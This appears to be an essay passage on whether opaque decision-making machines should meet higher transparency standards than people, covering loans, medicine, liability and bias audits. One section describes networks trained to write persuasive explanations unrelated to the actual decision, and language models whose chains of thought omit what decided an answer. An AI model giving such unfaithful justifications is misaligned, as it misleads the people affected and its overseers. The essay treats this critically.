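A bank that chose the machine that keeps a poorer record of how it reaches decisions could point out that its loan officers never kept a better one. An officer's brain uses very little power, and nobody can reconstruct how it decided to refuse a loan. Banks, courts and hospitals have always let people make decisions this way, so it can seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

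### The double-standard argument

The best-known version of this complaint comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Their argument has three premises:

- Opaque machines, whose workings nobody can follow, are at least as transparent as people, because nobody can trace a brain and people often make up their reasons afterwards.
- People still trust other people to make important decisions.
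- A machine that is as transparent as a trusted person shouldn't have to meet a higher standard.

If all three are true, the bank needs to give only the sort of reason for its model's decision that a loan officer would give, such as "debts too high". Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, but they object to demands that it expose a machine's inner workings.

There is good evidence that people make up reasons. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give each person the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

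A more famous study is weaker evidence. It found that Israeli judges approved about 65% of parole requests just after a food break and almost none just before the next one. No judge would have given hunger as a reason. But critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who tend to do worse, often had their cases heard last before a break.

### Where people and machines differ

Even a made-up reason can influence the later decisions of the person who gives it. When Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose again, people tended to pick the face they had originally rejected but then defended. A loan officer who tells the woman that debts of 1,100 euros a month are too high will also face complaints after approving a similar applicant with debts of 1,200. The officer's reason may therefore be a fairly good guide to future decisions even if it explains the past one poorly. A model can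 produce the same sentence without any effect on its next decision, so the premise that machines are at least as transparent as people is too simple.

People also don't always trust each other to decide without a record. Judges and many officials have to give written reasons, and *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) notes that demands for justification are strictest in legal decisions and safety-critical work. Employers can also question, punish or replace someone who decides badly. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need the threat of punishment only because they can have bad motives, which machines lack. But the bank that chose the machine can have bad motives too.

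A judge's written reasons don't record what happened in the judge's brain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, explain that American appeals judges check whether the reasons in a ruling are sound, and ask what moved the trial judge only in extreme cases such as bribery. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable model that nobody can explain, provided someone can justify its decisions. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that showing why a decision is correct does more for fairness than showing how the algorithm works. The comparison with courts therefore supports a duty to justify decisions, but not a duty to store a machine's intermediate states.

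In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that people and AI systems need not be held to the same standard even if they are equally transparent. Hill says people's hidden processes are stable, similar across people, and fairly safe, whereas those of AI systems change quickly and differ widely. A model might also discriminate in new ways. A manager who suspects a loan officer of prejudice knows roughly what to look for, but might never think to check whether a model penalises people who apply at night. Hill doesn't measure how stable or safe either kind of process is, and human prejudice has harmed many people. The argument is most convincing for new kinds of machine with a short history of use.

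People may make familiar kinds of error, but different people make different ones. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan officers who each decide 1,000 applications a year, and 5% of applicants have recently changed jobs. If ten officers wrongly refuse everyone who has changed jobs, they turn away 500 people. If one model with the same fault decided every application, it would turn away 50,000. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, by Williams, Cloete and colleagues, lists this scaling up of existing flaws among the known dangers of automated decisions. But a pattern in 50,000 refusals is easier to notice, and on ordinary hardware the bank can correct the fault everywhere at once.

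Zerilli and colleagues answer that some people's decisions also affect millions, as when a supreme court sets a precedent. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. By that rule, a model that decides a million loan applications should meet the standard for a supreme court, which publishes its reasons, rather than the one for a single loan officer. Strict demands on widely used models are therefore compatible with treating people and machines alike.

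Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. Engineers can often describe and change an algorithm's design, which nobody can do for a brain, so people are more responsible for what algorithms do. People also have a right to privacy that machines lack. The argument from design fits a digital chip better than a tangle of nanowires, which may be nearly as hard to inspect as a brain. The argument from responsibility still applies, because somebody chose to use the nanowires.

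### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

In medicine, the double-standard argument compares machines with drugs as well as people. The philosopher Alex London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Trials had shown that such treatments helped. London argues that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for that risk (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*). The English citizens' juries also preferred accuracy for strokes and kidney transplants.

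Hatherley and colleagues reply that a model's accuracy isn't the same as its effect on patients, because a doctor has to act on its output. Suppose that 100 patients have tumours that their doctors would otherwise miss. An opaque model flags 95 of them, but the doctors act on only 80% of its warnings, so 76 patients benefit. A model that doctors can understand flags 90, the doctors act on 90% of its warnings, and 81 patients benefit. They cite research in which experts were especially likely to reject advice from systems they found opaque. They also cite Cynthia Rudin's view that simple models can often match the accuracy of complex ones, in which case doctors can use a model they understand without losing accuracy.

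*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) collects experiments that support distinguishing a model's accuracy from its results in use. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time, mostly because they stuck to their own answers. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those using an 85% accurate system did worse than those using a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

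These results don't show that explanations would solve the problem. In most of the experiments Buijsman reviews, telling people which factors had influenced the system made little or no difference to their performance. In a few studies, researchers designed explanations to make the answer easy to check, and these did help.

London's comparison with drugs suggests a better test than either accuracy or explanation. Regulators judge a drug by what happens to patients who take it, so they could judge a diagnostic model by what happens when doctors use it. The Swedish MASAI trial did something close to this for breast screening, with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers than those following the usual procedure and had 44% less reading to do. That is good evidence for relying on accuracy shown in trials, although nobody compared the system with a more explainable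 one.

### Explanations made to order

Edward Lee, who helped propose precision-timed processors, says in his talk *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?* that a duty to explain could also backfire. If the law only required a bank to disclose its algorithm's steps, the bank could let each customer download several gigabytes of arithmetic, which would help an applicant no more than the 20,000 pages of multiplications.

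Lee is more worried about a law that demands convincing reasons. Developers could train one neural network to write explanations for decisions and a second to tell those explanations from ones written by people, and each would improve by competing with the other. The first might eventually be able to justify any decision persuasively in no more than a dozen steps, whether or not those steps had played any part in the decision. Applicants would then find refusals harder to overturn than if they had received no explanation.

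Language models can write fluent reasons for almost any conclusion, and their chains of thought can leave out what decided an answer. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, nonetheless defends explanations that people can understand even if they aren't fully faithful to the network's calculations. Such simplification is reasonable if the explanation still predicts what the model does, but dangerous if the explanation is merely convincing.

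The law can reduce this danger by requiring testable explanations. If the bank writes that the woman would have got the loan with monthly debts of 1,000 euros, an auditor can run the model with that figure. This would soon expose a made-up claim, but a true one could still mislead if a different postcode would also have got her the loan and the bank left that out. The auditor would therefore have to test factors that the letter doesn't mention.

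### Paying for harm without knowing its cause

Someone can answer for a machine without being able to trace it. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that scientists can take responsibility for the results of opaque AI systems, and the law can place a similar responsibility on a business.

Suppose a warehouse robot runs on an analog chip that keeps learning and stores none of its states. The robot's arm hits a worker and breaks her shoulder, and nobody can find out why it moved. Under strict liability, the operator still owes her compensation. If she loses 40,000 euros, she can collect that amount without a record of the chip's computation.

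Liability also gives the operator a reason to choose its machines carefully. If it has 1,000 of these robots and expects one such injury a year, insurance will cost at least 40 euros per robot. If the current chip saves only 30 euros' worth of electricity per robot and a more predictable chip would prevent the injuries, the operator loses money by keeping the current one. Compulsory insurance helps ensure victims get paid even if the operator goes bankrupt. Many countries already make nuclear plant operators liable regardless of fault and require them to have financial cover.

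Insurers can set such prices without understanding the chip, but they need data from enough accidents. By chance, a fleet that averages one injury a year will have three or more in about 8% of years, and a fleet that averages three will have one or none in about 20%. An insurer might therefore take several years to tell a fairly safe chip from one that is three times as dangerous.

Some liability that people call strict still requires evidence. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, normally require an injured person to prove that the product was defective. A court can presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This helps people injured by untraceable machines, although the manufacturer can contest the presumption.

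Licensing could keep dangerous machines out of use before they hurt anyone. Countries license human drivers without tracing what happens in their brains, after an examiner has watched them drive for perhaps 40 minutes. But the examiner can assume that someone who stops for a cyclist will also stop for a child on a scooter. Hill's argument suggests that nobody can assume this about a learning chip, so it would need far more tests than a human driver and would have to repeat them as it changed.

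Even if the worker is fully compensated, the operator may not learn how to prevent the next injury. Günther and Kasirzadeh illustrate the value of knowing the cause with the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. Its software relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor gave a false reading. Engineers could not have learned from the families' compensation that the software needed a second sensor. But knowing the cause wasn't enough by itself, since airlines kept flying the model until a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019.

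The warehouse engineers could recreate the accident with a dummy and try out a repair. But if the fault occurs once in 100,000 lifts, they would need about 300,000 lifts without a failure to be 95% confident that the repair had made it rarer. The 1,000 robots could do this in 300 lifts each. If every chip has its own irregularities, though, the fleet might pass this test even if one robot is still dangerous.

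The worker may also need a record to contest the operator's version of events. The operator might claim that she stepped over a safety line. If she did, many legal systems would reduce the compensation it owes her. Video and a time-stamped log of the arm's movements could show whether she did, without a record of the chip's internal states.

A court can't easily put a price on being refused a loan, so the person refused needs reasons she can dispute. Buijsman points out that people may agree with a decision-maker about all the facts and still object to the reasoning, but they can't object properly unless they know what the reasoning was.

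Discrimination could go unnoticed too. Suppose the worker suspects that the robot is slower to stop for short people, most of whom are women. If half the workforce are women and nine of the 12 people injured so far were women, that proves little, because chance alone would produce nine or more women about 7% of the time. The insurer pays the same amount whatever the cause, so it has little reason to investigate.

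Buijsman reports the philosopher Maya Krishnan's argument that people can detect bias from the pattern of outcomes without an explanation of the model. An auditor could send a tall dummy and a short one towards the robot 1,000 times each. If the robot stopped too late eight times for the tall dummy and 40 times for the short one, the bias would be clear. As with the paired loan applications, the auditor would need no trace, but the worker still couldn't prove that the robot hit her because of her height.
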